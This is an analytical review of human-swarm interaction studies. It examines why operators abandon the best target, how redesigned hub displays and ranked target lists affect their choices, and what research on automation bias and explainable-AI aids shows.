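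The command counts are clearer. With the baseline, the individual-drone group issued almost nine *investigate* commands per decision, and the hub-centred group issued fewer than five. (This direct count is a little below the figure that Cody and colleagues' command rates imply.) Six commands are enough to raise a target's support from zero to 30%, so many of the individual-drone group's commands must have been unnecessary or have gone to targets that the swarm didn't choose.

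The waste probably occurred before support reached 30%, perhaps because operators repeated commands before they could see the effect of the first ones. The missing outline at 30% doesn't fit the timing, since both groups issued the *decide* command about 35 seconds after support reached that level.

The individual-drone group always used the baseline second, and its perception score rose from 58.6% to 80.0%. Inexperience may therefore explain some of its low awareness in the first trial, although the baseline also required operators to follow the swarms more closely. The group's overall success rate stayed at 75%, so whatever these operators learned did not lead to better choices.

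### Summary displays in other swarm tasks

The idea of replacing a swarm's members with a simple shape is older than these experiments. Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016), in *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States*, asked people to predict how a moving swarm would develop. One display showed every robot's position and heading, and another showed only the swarm's average position and an ellipse around it. The other two showed a few "leaders", at the edge of the swarm in one and spread evenly through it in the other.

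People predicted as accurately with the ellipse as with full information, and less accurately with the leaders. An ellipse takes five numbers to describe (two for its centre, two for its size and one for its angle), whereas the positions and headings of 200 drones take 600. Roundtree and colleagues report that the ellipse was preferred when little data could get through.

The result applies only partly to choosing targets. An ellipse shows a swarm's position and spread, which an operator needs to predict its movement. In a best-of-n decision, the hub stays still while drones inside it switch the target they favour, so an ellipse around 200 drones would look much the same whether they favoured the best target or the worst.

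Radial displays address this problem more directly. They surround the hub with a shape that stretches toward growing support, so the operator can see which direction the swarm prefers and how strongly. Ashcraft and colleagues used one in their beacon experiment, but all their participants had it, so the experiment can't show whether it works better than a map of individual robots. The direction can also be ambiguous when a near target and a far one lie on roughly the same line from the hub, which is also when environmental bias is a danger.

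Summaries can also hide details the operator needs. In another earlier experiment that Roundtree and colleagues describe, people directed a swarm towards some places and away from others, sometimes with obstacles in the way. They did worse with summary displays than when they could see every robot. Outlines and arrows don't show where the robots are inside the shape, or whether a few are about to hit something. Operators need that detail to steer a swarm, but when choosing its destination they mainly need to know how many drones support each option.

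The case for summaries strengthens as swarms grow. Drawn at the size used in the experiment, four swarms of 10,000 drones would need about 23% more space than the whole screen, even without a map. Roundtree and colleagues expect any benefit of watching individual drones to disappear at around that scale. Four hub icons would take up the same space as before, so the number of swarms and targets limits a hub-centred display, not the number of drones.

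Newer work has not settled how much of the benefit comes from hiding the drones. Wattearachchi and colleagues tested a single tablet interface in 2025, with no second display for comparison. Adams, who worked on both 2020 analyses, returned to the design of these displays in *Improving Transparency in Human-Collective Visualizations* (Bhagat Smith, Baskaran and Adams, 2024).

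## Why do operators reject the highest-value target, and do redesigned displays prevent it?

People who used the hub-centred display knew more about their swarms and chose the best target more often than people who used the individual-drone display. But the target they told a swarm to abandon was often the best one in range. In the experiments that Roundtree and colleagues compared, the highest-value target made up 43.6% of abandoned targets with the hub-centred display and 32.4% with the individual-drone display. The figures were 48.8% and 42.1% for hard decisions, and 33.3% and 31.2% for easy ones. These differences between the displays were not statistically significant.

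These are shares of abandoned targets, and operators rarely abandoned any. They issued about 0.1 *abandon* commands per decision with either display, or roughly one per person over twelve decisions. Roundtree and colleagues also averaged the operators' individual percentages, so someone who abandoned only the best target scored 100% and counted as much as someone who abandoned ten targets. Individual scores ranged from 0 to 100% with both displays, and the medians (38% and 26%) were lower than the averages.

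### How often did it happen?

The trials with the baseline, in which a swarm cannot decide without the operator, show how much the share depends on its denominator. The first two rows below come from *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*, in which Roundtree and colleagues report results for both algorithms. The last row is the product of the first two and is only approximate, because the shares are averages of percentages.

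| | Individual drones, corrected algorithm | Hubs, corrected algorithm | Individual drones, baseline | Hubs, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best target's share of abandoned targets | 32.4% | 43.6% | 18.6% | 21.0% |
| *Abandon* commands per decision | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Best target rejected, per 100 decisions | 3.2 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

The highest-value target's share of all abandoned targets fell by half, a significant difference, when the same operators switched from the hub-centred display to the baseline. But the estimated number of times they rejected that target hardly changed. The share fell because operators abandoned more targets with the baseline, and most of the additional ones were lower-value targets.

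The command counts are probably too low. Each intervention is an *abandon* command for a target that already had support, so there should be at least as many commands as interventions, but again there are fewer. With hubs and the corrected algorithm, the group made about 62 interventions, but 0.09 commands per decision over 336 decisions gives only about 30 commands.

If the estimates use interventions instead of command counts, those for the hub-centred display rise to about 8 rejections per 100 decisions with the corrected algorithm and 9 with the baseline. Those for the individual-drone display become 4 and 6. Switching algorithms still makes little difference to the hub-centred group, but by this measure that group rejected the best target more often than the individual-drone group did.

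Rejections were therefore uncommon on either count, but unless the operator cancels a rejection, the resulting choice is always scored as wrong. The hub-centred group got 39 of 336 decisions wrong with the corrected algorithm, and between 13 and 27 rejections could account for a third to two thirds of those errors.

The share is also higher than random clicking would produce. Each hub starts with at least four targets in range, so an operator who abandoned one at random would pick the best at most 25% of the time, while a rough 95% interval for the hub-centred average runs from 31% to 56%. Part of the excess may arise because the command requires a target to have at least two supporters. Early in a decision, only two or three targets may have that many, and the best one is usually among them.

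### Five possible reasons

Roundtree and colleagues suspect that the hub-centred target icons made value hard to see because they show it only in their upper half. At the icon size the researchers assumed when measuring clutter, that green upper half is about 41 pixels wide and 21 high. Brightness also shows small differences poorly. Values ran from 67 to 100, so if the brightness scale started at zero, the worst target would still have looked two thirds as bright as the best.

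Faint shading could easily make someone confuse a target worth 95 with one worth 90, but it doesn't explain why the share halved under the baseline, when the same people looked at the same icons. Practice might explain the drop, since the baseline always came last. But these operators had already picked the best target in 88% of decisions with the corrected algorithm, which would have been difficult if they couldn't read the icons.

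Confusing labels are a weaker explanation, because the individual-drone group often mixed up hub and target numbers but had the lower rejection share.

Some operators clearly misunderstood the *abandon* command. It only needs to be issued once, but a few people kept repeating it, and up to 25% of their *abandon* commands in hard decisions were redundant. The display probably misled them. When a hub moves, a few drones can fail to follow it. Commands pass only inside the hub, so these lost drones never receive the *abandon* command, and the pop-up window still counted them as supporters. An operator who saw 2% support after abandoning a target could reasonably conclude that the command had failed.

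This explains repeated commands better than it explains the first one. The hub-centred group also rated *abandon* as the most effective of the three commands under the corrected algorithm (6.2 out of 7, compared with 5.6 for *decide* and 4.8 for *investigate*), so they at least believed that it did what they wanted.

The same problem can also arise from a slip, when the operator issues the wrong type of command. The operator selects a command type, then the swarm and the target, and clicks to commit. Most commands were *investigate*, often issued several times in a row for a good target. An operator who had *abandon* selected by mistake would therefore tend to abandon the target they meant to support, which would push the share above chance. Bhagat Smith and colleagues report that operators of the old hub-centred display cancelled an average of 0.4 *abandon* commands each, out of the one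 or two they issued, so second thoughts were fairly common.

A fourth possibility, which the papers don't discuss, is that operators correctly read a display that was wrong. If the 10% error in each drone's estimate is a standard deviation, the first two reports on each target will rank a target worth 95 below one worth 90 about 29% of the time. An operator who acts sensibly on those numbers may therefore abandon the better target.

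The mistake would also tend to last, because once a swarm drops a target, its drones stop bringing back the reports that would correct the estimate. Distant targets get fewer visits and stay uncertain for longer, which fits the higher share in hard decisions. An operator could avoid this by waiting for more reports before abandoning a target, but the swarm might commit first.

### Leaving a target for another swarm

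The last explanation is that some rejections were good decisions. Operators had to prevent mergers, and when two swarms that choose their own targets both favour the same one, the direct way to keep them apart is to make one swarm abandon it. In the two-hub example, the best allocation requires Hub I to give up target A, which would appear in the experiment's records as an operator rejecting Hub I's highest-value target.

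Roundtree and colleagues recognise this possibility in their design advice. They suggest that a target's pop-up window should show the swarm that has abandoned it in red, so that the operator can concentrate on the other swarms in case the target is the best one for a swarm nearby. However, their analysis of rejections doesn't separate such cases from mistakes.

The task layout gave operators many opportunities to hold a target back. If targets lie in random directions from their hubs, about 47% of those at 150 m and about 56% of those at 350 m also start within another swarm's range. Conflicts should therefore be slightly more common in hard decisions, where the best target is far from the hub. This is in the same direction as the rise from 33% in easy decisions to 49% in hard ones, but the effect looks too small to explain that rise by itself.

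There is some evidence that operators checked before they acted. Each target has a pop-up window that lists every swarm's support for it, which would help an operator decide which swarm should have the target. This window was open for 34% of abandoned targets with the hub-centred display and the corrected algorithm, and for 24% with the individual-drone display. But it was closed for most abandoned targets, and these figures include both good and bad targets.

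The baseline is a better test because a baseline swarm can't take a target by itself, so nobody has to abandon a target to save it for another swarm. If most rejections had been deliberate reservations, rejections should have become much rarer under the baseline. The share fell, but the estimated number of rejections per decision stayed about the same. This suggests that reservations were not the main cause, unless operators kept up a habit from the earlier trials.

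The experimenters could probably tell from their logs whether a rejection was deliberate. It probably was if another swarm was already supporting the rejected target and later moved there, but it was probably a mistake if no swarm took the target. Neither paper reports this breakdown.

### Why didn't better awareness prevent it?

The hub-centred group rejected a larger share of good targets than the individual-drone group, even though it answered far more probe questions correctly. The difference of 11 percentage points may be due to chance, since its rough 95% interval runs from 5 points in the hub-centred display's favour to 27 points against it.

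Even if the gap is real, the two results are compatible. Operators who reject the best target in 4 or 8 of every 100 decisions can still be well informed the rest of the time. Many of the probe questions also tested other knowledge, such as which swarms supported which targets, so a person could answer those perfectly and still misjudge a target's value. At least one question asked for the highest-value target available to a particular swarm, but Roundtree and colleagues report accuracy only by level of awareness, so we can't tell how well people answered it.

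Roundtree and colleagues also suggest that the questions distracted operators, who may have lost track of the swarms while answering. Distraction is unlikely to be the main reason, because questions interrupted the hub-centred group even more often under the baseline, where two thirds of the questions came in the middle of an action, yet the best target's share of abandoned targets went down.

Better awareness could even increase the share. An operator who notices that Hub II needs target A is more likely to make Hub I abandon that target than one who watches each swarm separately. Unless we know which rejections were deliberate, we can't treat a high share as a measure of poor understanding.

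### Overlooking a target and rejecting it

An operator can fail to use the best target in two different ways, by overlooking it or by ruling it out. SEEV, a model of visual attention, helps to separate them. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues developed it in the early 2000s, largely to predict where pilots look in a cockpit. The name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. In its simple additive form, the chance that a person looks at an area depends on

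$$sS - fE_f + xE_x + vV$$

where $S$ is how much the area stands out, $E_f$ is the effort of looking there, $E_x$ is how often the person expects something new to appear and $V$ is how much the information matters to the task. The small letters are weights. $V$ refers to the usefulness of looking, so it is not the same as target value.

Suppose a swarm has a good target 150 m away and a slightly better one at 350 m. The near target gains support quickly, so its blue half brightens and then its outline turns blue, which makes it salient. Because it changes often, the operator also learns to expect changes there. The distant target changes slowly and stays dim, and seeing which swarms support it takes the effort of right-clicking it and reading a window. Only SEEV's value term favours the distant target, and only if the operator already suspects that the target matters. SEEV therefore predicts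 that operators will tend to overlook distant targets, which would add to the swarm's own environmental bias against them.

But operators must select a target before they can abandon it, so an operator who rejects the best target has looked at its icon at least briefly. A low chance of noticing that icon therefore can't be the direct cause. The operator may still have missed other things, such as the green half of the icon, a better estimate that arrived a moment later, or the fact that the alternatives were worse, which requires looking at them too.

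By the earlier estimates, between a third and two thirds of the hub-centred group's wrong decisions did not involve rejecting the best target. In those cases the operator may have overlooked it, misjudged it without issuing a command, or acted too late. Brighter icons and alerts should help operators notice targets they would otherwise overlook. They will help less when an operator has seen the target and decided against it, and not at all when the operator wants to save it for another swarm.

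The four-swarm experiments did not test SEEV. None tracked operators' eyes, so Roundtree and colleagues used mouse clicks instead and recommended eye-tracking for later work. Clicks are a poor guide because an operator can study an icon without clicking it, or click it without taking in its value. A proper test would record whether operators looked at the values of a target and its alternatives in the seconds before they abandoned that target.

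### The Simple and Informed displays

Bhagat Smith and colleagues redesigned the hub-centred display partly to stop operators from abandoning good targets. They replaced the four shaded quadrants on each hub icon with a vertical progress bar. Its yellow section shows how many drones favour the most supported target and rises towards a dotted line at 50% of the swarm. An orange section then shows how many have committed. The target's number appears beneath the bar, so the operator no longer has to open a window to learn which target a swarm prefers. In SEEV's terms, this reduces the effort of looking. A red X now covers an abandoned target, which the old display marked only with a red outline.

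Both new displays also forecast the effect of a command before the operator commits to it. In the Simple version, a tick means the command should help, a dash means it should make no difference, and a prohibition sign means it should do harm. The Informed version adds a second number to each hub for the target the swarm currently rates highest, with a blue bar showing how likely the swarm is to choose it. Arrows and light shading show how far a command would move each bar.

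When an operator considers abandoning a target, the Informed display forecasts where its supporters will go by dividing them among the remaining targets in proportion to each target's current support. For example, if 40 drones favour target A, 60 favour B and 20 favour C, the forecast for abandoning C is that 8 of its supporters will move to A and 12 to B.

Real drones don't behave quite like this. They become uncommitted, and under the swarm's basic recruitment rule, how strongly a target attracts them depends on its value as well as its support. If A is worth 1.0 and B is worth 0.7, they should gain almost equal numbers of C's former supporters. The forecast therefore understates A's gain, even before correcting for distance. Bhagat Smith and colleagues acknowledge that predictions based only on the current state may have been inaccurate.

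The researchers tested the two displays on about two dozen people (the paper gives 25, but its breakdowns add up to 24), each of whom used both in random order. The participants were older than the earlier group, with an average age of nearly 37. The comparison results for the old display came from the 28 people whom Cody and colleagues had tested with the corrected algorithm.

| | Old hub-centred display | Simple | Informed |
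|---|---|---|---|
| Best target's share of abandoned targets | 43.6% | 6.9% | 13.2% |
| The same, hard decisions | 48.7% | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| Redundant *abandon* commands | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct choices, all decisions | 88.4% | 89.0% | 89.7% |
| Correct choices, easy decisions | 94.4% | 96.9% | 91.8% |
| Correct choices, hard decisions | 81.4% | 81.0% | 87.5% |
| Average decision time | 4.0 min | 4.4 min | 4.4 min |
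| Commands per decision | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Probe questions correct | 89.9% | 63.8% | 64.4% |

The best target's share of abandoned targets fell steeply, and redundant commands almost disappeared. The red X probably explains much of the drop in redundant commands, since it shows operators that the command has worked. It can't prevent the first command because it appears only afterwards.

Accuracy stayed near 89%. It was higher with the Informed display than with the Simple display for hard decisions and lower for easy ones, but neither difference was significant. In hard decisions, operators chose significantly more valuable targets with Informed than with Simple (97.0 against 95.9 on the 100-point scale), but they also rejected the best target significantly more often.

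Bhagat Smith and colleagues think the arrows may have confused operators. The second number on the hub could also have misled them. It identifies the target the swarm currently rates highest, which may not be the best one while estimates are still noisy or before any drone has found the best target. An operator who trusted the number might abandon other targets too early, including the best one.

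### Did operators really reject fewer good targets?

The redesign increased use of the *abandon* command from about 0.1 times per decision to 1.0 with Simple and 1.3 with Informed. Multiplying these rates by the shares makes the improvement look different, though this is a rough calculation that uses averages and compares separate studies.

| Per 100 decisions | Old hub-centred display | Simple | Informed |
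|---|---|---|---|
| *Abandon* commands | 10 | 100 | 130 |
| Best target rejected | 4 | 7 | 17 |
| Other targets abandoned | 6 | 93 | 113 |

By these figures, people rejected the best target at least as often as before. Its share of all rejections may have fallen because people rejected so many more poor targets, as it did when operators switched from the corrected algorithm to the baseline.

The exact numbers are unreliable. Bhagat Smith and colleagues left out decisions in which the operator issued no commands, and including them lowers the estimates for Simple and Informed to about 6 and 15 per 100 decisions. The Informed estimate still looks too high. Operators almost never cancelled a rejection, so nearly every rejection of the highest-value target should have led to a wrong choice. Swarms in the Informed group chose the wrong target in only about 10 of every 100 decisions, so the true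 figure is unlikely to be much above 10. The estimate comes from multiplying averages, which overstates how many good targets were rejected because people who abandoned many targets probably abandoned mostly poor ones.

The old display's estimate could be off in the other direction, since the intervention counts suggest about 8 rejections per 100 decisions, which would be slightly above the rate for Simple. The data are compatible with a small improvement, no change or a deterioration. They don't support the conclusion that the new displays cut rejections to a sixth or a third of their former level, although the fall in the share might give that impression.

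The rise in *abandon* commands was at least partly intended. Bhagat Smith and colleagues expected operators to speed up decisions by ruling out poor targets, and the forecasts encouraged this. The strategy is reasonable because drones that stop visiting a poor target can support a better one. But decisions were no faster than before, and operators issued about twice as many commands for similar accuracy.

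The new task was also harder, which may hide a benefit of the redesigned displays. In the earlier experiment, targets disappeared as swarms moved to them, so some second decisions had only three candidates. In the new one, each swarm always had at least four, and the researchers kept the difficulty of easy and hard decisions consistent throughout. Operators were as accurate as before despite the harder task, so the displays may have helped. But no group used the old display on the new task, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

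The same change could have reduced rejections for reasons unrelated to the display. If swarms always had enough targets of their own, operators would have had less reason to save one swarm's best target for another. Bhagat Smith and colleagues also describe the *investigate* command as moving 20 drones, twice as many as in the papers by Roundtree and colleagues. If the command did change, operators could build up support for a good target faster and had less need to block its rivals.

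Probe accuracy is just as hard to compare. The researchers replaced some yes-or-no questions, such as "Is Site 16 likely to be selected by Swarm III?", with harder ones, such as "Which Swarm can select the optimal site faster by investigating Site 16?" A guess is right half the time on the first kind and a quarter of the time on the second. Someone who knew 80% of the answers and guessed the rest would therefore score about 90% on the first kind and 85% on the second. The other 20 points or so of the drop must come from harder content, a harder task or a display that showed less information.

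Operators relied less on pop-up windows for targets with the new displays. They right-clicked targets 11 or 12 times on average, compared with 82 with the old display. The old count appears to cover both halves of a trial and the new ones only one half, but halving the old count still leaves a drop of about 70%. Operators used the windows for hubs more, however. With the same adjustment, they opened or closed them about 15 times per half with the old display, 38 times with Simple and 28 with Informed. The progress bar was supposed to make these windows less necessary, but operators apparently still wanted exact numbers.

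The forecasts predict each command's effect on only one swarm, a limitation that a better prediction rule wouldn't remove. In the two-hub example, an operator who tells Hub I to abandon target A is making the right choice for the group, but a forecast for Hub I alone would probably mark the command as harmful. A display that discourages every rejection of a swarm's best target would prevent some mistakes, but it would also discourage the one kind of rejection that needs a human overview. To avoid this, the software would have to compare the swarms' options and warn the operator only when no other swarm had a better use for the target.

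## What does a ranked list of targets do to the operator's choice?

Software that compares all the swarms' options could show the results in a ranking interface, which orders targets, or pairings of targets and swarms, by a computed score. The operator would then not have to compare shades of green or open pop-up windows. But whoever designs the score makes part of the choice in advance, and the operator may not notice when the score is wrong.

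### How a score sets the order

The simplest score is a weighted sum. The software rates each target from 0 to 1 on several qualities, multiplies each rating by a weight and adds the results. With four qualities, the score of target $j$ is

$$\text{score}_j = w_v v_j + w_n n_j + w_u u_j + w_c c_j$$

where $v_j$ is the target's value, $n_j$ its nearness, $u_j$ its urgency (how soon the opportunity will pass) and $c_j$ the confidence in the value estimate. The weights $w$ add up to 1.

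Suppose a swarm is choosing a site for a temporary weather station. Nearness is 1 minus the site's distance as a fraction of a 500 m search limit, so a site 350 m away gets 0.30. The last two columns give each site's total score under two sets of weights, with the weights listed in the order value, nearness, urgency, confidence.

| Site | Value | Nearness | Urgency | Confidence | Weights 0.60, 0.15, 0.15, 0.10 | Weights 0.55, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 |
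|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge (350 m) | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Meadow (150 m) | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.780 | 0.773 |
| Quarry (250 m) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.710 | 0.700 |

Moving 0.05 of the weight from value to nearness puts Meadow ahead of Ridge. Meadow also wins with the original weights if the software measures nearness against the farthest site (350 m) instead of the search limit, because Ridge then gets 0 for nearness and Meadow 0.57. An operator who sees only the order can't tell that the top two sites are almost tied.

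Noise can also reverse the ranking. Ridge's lead of 0.015 would be twice its standard error only after about 100 reports on each site, assuming that the 10% error in each drone's estimate of value is a standard deviation, the errors are independent and the other ratings are exact. A swarm needs only 60 supporters to commit to a site, so it could commit before the ranking is reliable.

Weighting nearness also brings back the environmental bias that interaction delay was meant to correct. Adding confidence to the score has a similar effect, because estimates for distant targets tend to be less certain. It also raises a poor site's score when the estimate of its quality is certain. A range around each score would show the uncertainty without mixing it with quality.

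### Ranking targets, pairings or whole allocations

A ranked list of targets shows which site is best, but an operator with several swarms needs to know which swarm should go where. In the earlier two-hub example, Hub I can reach A (100) and B (95), and Hub II can reach A and C (70). A list would put A first without showing that Hub II has the worse alternative. The Informed display, which names one best target for each swarm, would probably show A under both hubs.

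A list of target and swarm pairings is more specific, but it can still mislead. If the list ranks each pairing by its own value, sending Hub I to A ties with sending Hub II to A. An operator who works down the list may send Hub I to A and leave Hub II with C, which is the greedy shortcut to the assignment problem. The software could instead score each pairing by the best total value the whole group can reach if the operator accepts that pairing.

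| Pairing | Value of the pairing | Best group total with this pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Hub II goes to A | 100 | 195 |
| Hub I goes to B | 95 | 195 |
| Hub I goes to A | 100 | 170 |
| Hub II goes to C | 70 | 170 |

The right-hand column puts the two pairings of the best allocation at the top and shows that sending Hub I to A would lose the group 25 points. The operator can then weigh that loss against information the software doesn't have.

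The software could also recommend one complete allocation, which takes the least time to read but is the hardest advice to check. An operator could look through the few pairings that involve one doubtful target, but not the thousands of possible allocations. Showing the second-best allocation and its total score would at least let the operator see how much better the recommended one scored.

### What happens when the aid is wrong

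Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman compared several levels of recommendation in 2007, using a simulated military command task. Participants had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit on a map and choose a friendly unit to engage it, so they were choosing a pairing, as a swarm operator does. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe the four aids:

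- a list of possible pairings with facts such as distances, but no recommended order
- a list of all possible pairings in order of priority
- the top three pairings
- the single best pairing

The aids were right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other. Every aid made decisions more accurate when it was right. The gain was larger with a recommendation than with the plain list, and it grew as the recommendation narrowed from a full ranking to one option. Correct recommendations also made decisions significantly faster.

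When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of recommendation but not with the plain list. Even a full ranking did not protect people from a bad first choice, although it still showed them the better options. Parasuraman and his co-authors suggest that people with a ranking stopped evaluating each option themselves, as people with the plain list continued to do.

The drop was especially large with the aid that was right 80% of the time. People see fewer mistakes from a more reliable aid, so they have less reason to check it. Parasuraman and colleagues recommend a "moderate" level of automation for decisions, one that leaves room for the operator's input. Their evidence supports a sharper distinction between listing the options and ordering them, because even the lowest level of recommendation had the same weakness.

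A ranked list can lead to better or worse choices than a plain one, depending on how often its first entry is right. Suppose, for illustration, that operators choose correctly 80% of the time with a plain list. With a ranked list, they choose correctly 95% of the time when the first entry is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. A ranking that is right 80% of the time would then raise their overall accuracy to 84%, while one that is right 60% of the time would lower it to 73%. Even with the more accurate ranking, operators would miss most of the ranking's errors.

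A swarm ranking would probably be wrong most often about distant targets, where the swarm is also most likely to go wrong. If both favour the same near target, their agreement may reassure the operator without being independent evidence.

### Automation bias and reasonable reliance

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reserves the term automation bias for cases in which a person follows an aid despite having access to evidence against it. Following an aid that turns out to be wrong is therefore not necessarily a sign of bias. The bias is weak if the person follows the aid without looking at the evidence, and strong if they see the evidence and follow the aid anyway.

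Suppose a ranking puts Ridge first, but the latest reports in Ridge's pop-up window show that the site's value has dropped. An operator who sends the swarm there without opening the window shows the weak form, and one who reads the reports but still follows the ranking shows the strong form. If no drone has reported the drop yet, following the ranking is reasonable, even though it leads to the same wrong site. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude errors by people whose workload left them no fair chance to check.

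Automation bias can cause people to act wrongly or to do nothing when they should act. A display that lists only three targets makes a failure to act likely, because an operator may never consider a newly discovered target in fourth place. Jovchevski and his co-authors cite a flight-simulator experiment in which pilots acted wrongly. An automated checklist advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% did so despite contrary instrument readings, compared with 25% of pilots who had a traditional checklist.

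The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice that is better than their own judgement, often after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. Researchers would need to distinguish this from overrides made for a good reason, such as saving a target for another swarm.

The evidence on who is prone to automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The bias was weaker or absent when experts did realistic versions of their own work, which suggests that some earlier participants had little reason to check the advice. But Jovchevski and his co-authors cite a 2023 study in which wrong advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

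In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Participants identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain this but acknowledge they can't prove it.

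The survey experiment also gave people one judgement to make at a time, while a swarm operator has many competing tasks. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that people become complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. If so, an operator of four swarms is at greater risk of complacency than someone answering a questionnaire.

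Interfaces can counter the bias by making people stop and think, for instance by asking for their own choice before showing the ranking. With a swarm, this takes time the operator may not have. If an operator supervises four swarms and each takes about four minutes to decide, the operator has to make roughly one decision a minute, so a ten-second pause before each would use up a sixth of the operator's time.

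### Letting the operator change the weights

If a ranking goes wrong because its weights don't fit the mission, one remedy is to let the operator change them. Clare, Cummings and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested this in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (2012). Thirty people, only one with military experience, supervised four simulated vehicles, including aircraft and a boat. An automated planner scheduled the vehicles' tasks, and the operator could accept, reject or modify its plans.

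The planner could prioritize any of five goals: covering new areas, carrying out searches the operator had requested, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. Selected goals got a weight of 1.0 and unselected goals 0.05, except for destroying hostile targets, which got 0 when unselected. Ten people could select any combination of goals, ten could select only one at a time, and ten used a planner with fixed priorities. Each person completed two 20-minute missions, and in one of them they received new instructions every five minutes.

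| | Any combination | One goal at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the priorities per mission | 12.4 | 28.3 |
| Planning sessions with at least one change | 35.5% | 66.8% |
| Operators who destroyed a target when told not to | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

No operator with fixed priorities broke that rule either. The three groups did not differ significantly in how much area they searched, how many targets they found and tracked, or how many hostile targets they destroyed. But operators who could choose one goal at a time found more targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when their main instruction was to find targets.

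Clare and colleagues think having to switch goals so often led to the rule violations. This is plausible, but three violators are weak evidence. If they had been spread among the groups at random, all three would have fallen into the same group about 9% of the time.

People who could combine goals rated their performance and confidence significantly higher than either of the other groups did. Adjustable weights therefore made people feel they were doing better without measurably improving the overall result. This could be a problem if the added confidence made operators check the plans less carefully.

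The evidence that adjustable weights helped awareness is better. Some targets started as "unknown", and operators had to reclassify them when messages revealed what they were. Both groups with adjustable goals did this more accurately than the group with fixed priorities. People who could combine goals also answered questions about the mission more accurately than those limited to one goal (p = 0.013), though their advantage over the fixed-priority group fell just short of significance (p = 0.057). They also answered two of the messages in the changing mission faster. The groups did not differ in how busy they were.

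Being able to set priorities did not make the planner easy to understand. One participant who could combine goals wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." On-off weights are also coarse. In the weather-station example, selecting only value puts Ridge 0.08 ahead of Meadow, while also selecting nearness puts Meadow 0.30 ahead. Finer control would avoid such jumps, but Clare and his co-authors chose switches because people asked to adjust a number tend to stay too close to the starting value.

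They also describe an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues, in which six people planned drone missions in advance. Some versions of the interface let them change the weights on target value, risk, distance, mission time and the share of available missiles used. The plans with the best combination of value and time came from a version with fixed weights, but people rated the interface with the most control highest. Their comments showed that they had also considered risk and other factors that the scoring ignored. A plan can score worse because the operator chose badly or cared about something the score left out. An experimenter can't tell which without asking people why they changed a weight.

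### Ranking the operator's next action

*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent test of ranked advice. Its software recommends what the operator of six drones should do next in a simulated search-and-rescue task. The drones search a town divided into 25 to 50 areas, and the operator confirms possible sightings, deals with malfunctions and adjusts how the drones search.

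The software lists the available actions, predicts the result of each and shows the three with the highest expected benefit. It learned to estimate that benefit from recordings of a few human operators and about 1,000 simulated variations on them. The underlying score is again a weighted sum, which combines targets found with measures such as the area scanned, the waiting time for alerts and the number of detection errors. The designers set the weights, and operators could ignore the advice but not change the score.

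Forty people took part in the project. One group worked without advice and provided recordings for training. The other group completed two 20-minute missions with advice and two without, in balanced order. With advice, operators found 20% more targets and their drones scanned 26.2% more of the area. Their workload scores were almost the same (57.5 with advice and 58.9 without).

The result for targets is fairly weak. Its p-value of 0.04 comes from a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. The result for area is stronger (p = 0.002, also one-sided).

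Operators changed search settings or an area's difficulty rating 6.75 times on average with advice and 2.25 times without it. Of the 6.75 changes, 4.25 came directly from the software's suggestions, nearly all of the increase. The advice may have helped mainly by reminding people of useful controls they otherwise neglected. If so, a simple reminder might provide much of the benefit without any ranking.

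Barr and colleagues report that operators followed most of the advice, but the report doesn't separate good advice from bad. The experiment shows that the advice was useful on average, but it doesn't show whether operators could spot its mistakes. The software also couldn't use the written intelligence messages that operators received, so an operator who relied only on its top three suggestions would have missed actions based on those messages.

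An early version of the display put the drones' alerts and the software's advice in separate tabs. Operators felt pressure to answer the alerts and often missed important advice, so the researchers put both in one list, in different colours. Swarm operators could similarly miss a ranked list of targets if they had to look away from the map to read it.

### Explanations, uncertainty and language models

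Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, tested whether explaining software's advice helps people notice its mistakes. In the study, 57 people judged whether software had correctly identified cyberattacks on drones. One group saw only the software's verdicts, another could explore the reasons on a dashboard, and a third could ask a language model about them. The software was right on 14 of 20 alerts.

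| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreement with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a correct first judgement when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, but people who saw them did little better than the 70% they would have scored by accepting every verdict. They also became much more likely to give up a correct judgement when the software disagreed. The explanations seem to have done more to persuade people to trust the software than to help them find its errors.

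The language model looks worse than the dashboard on this last measure, but the difference may be due to chance. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the three groups differed overall. By a rough calculation from their averages, the gap between the two kinds of explanation is only about 1.5 standard errors.

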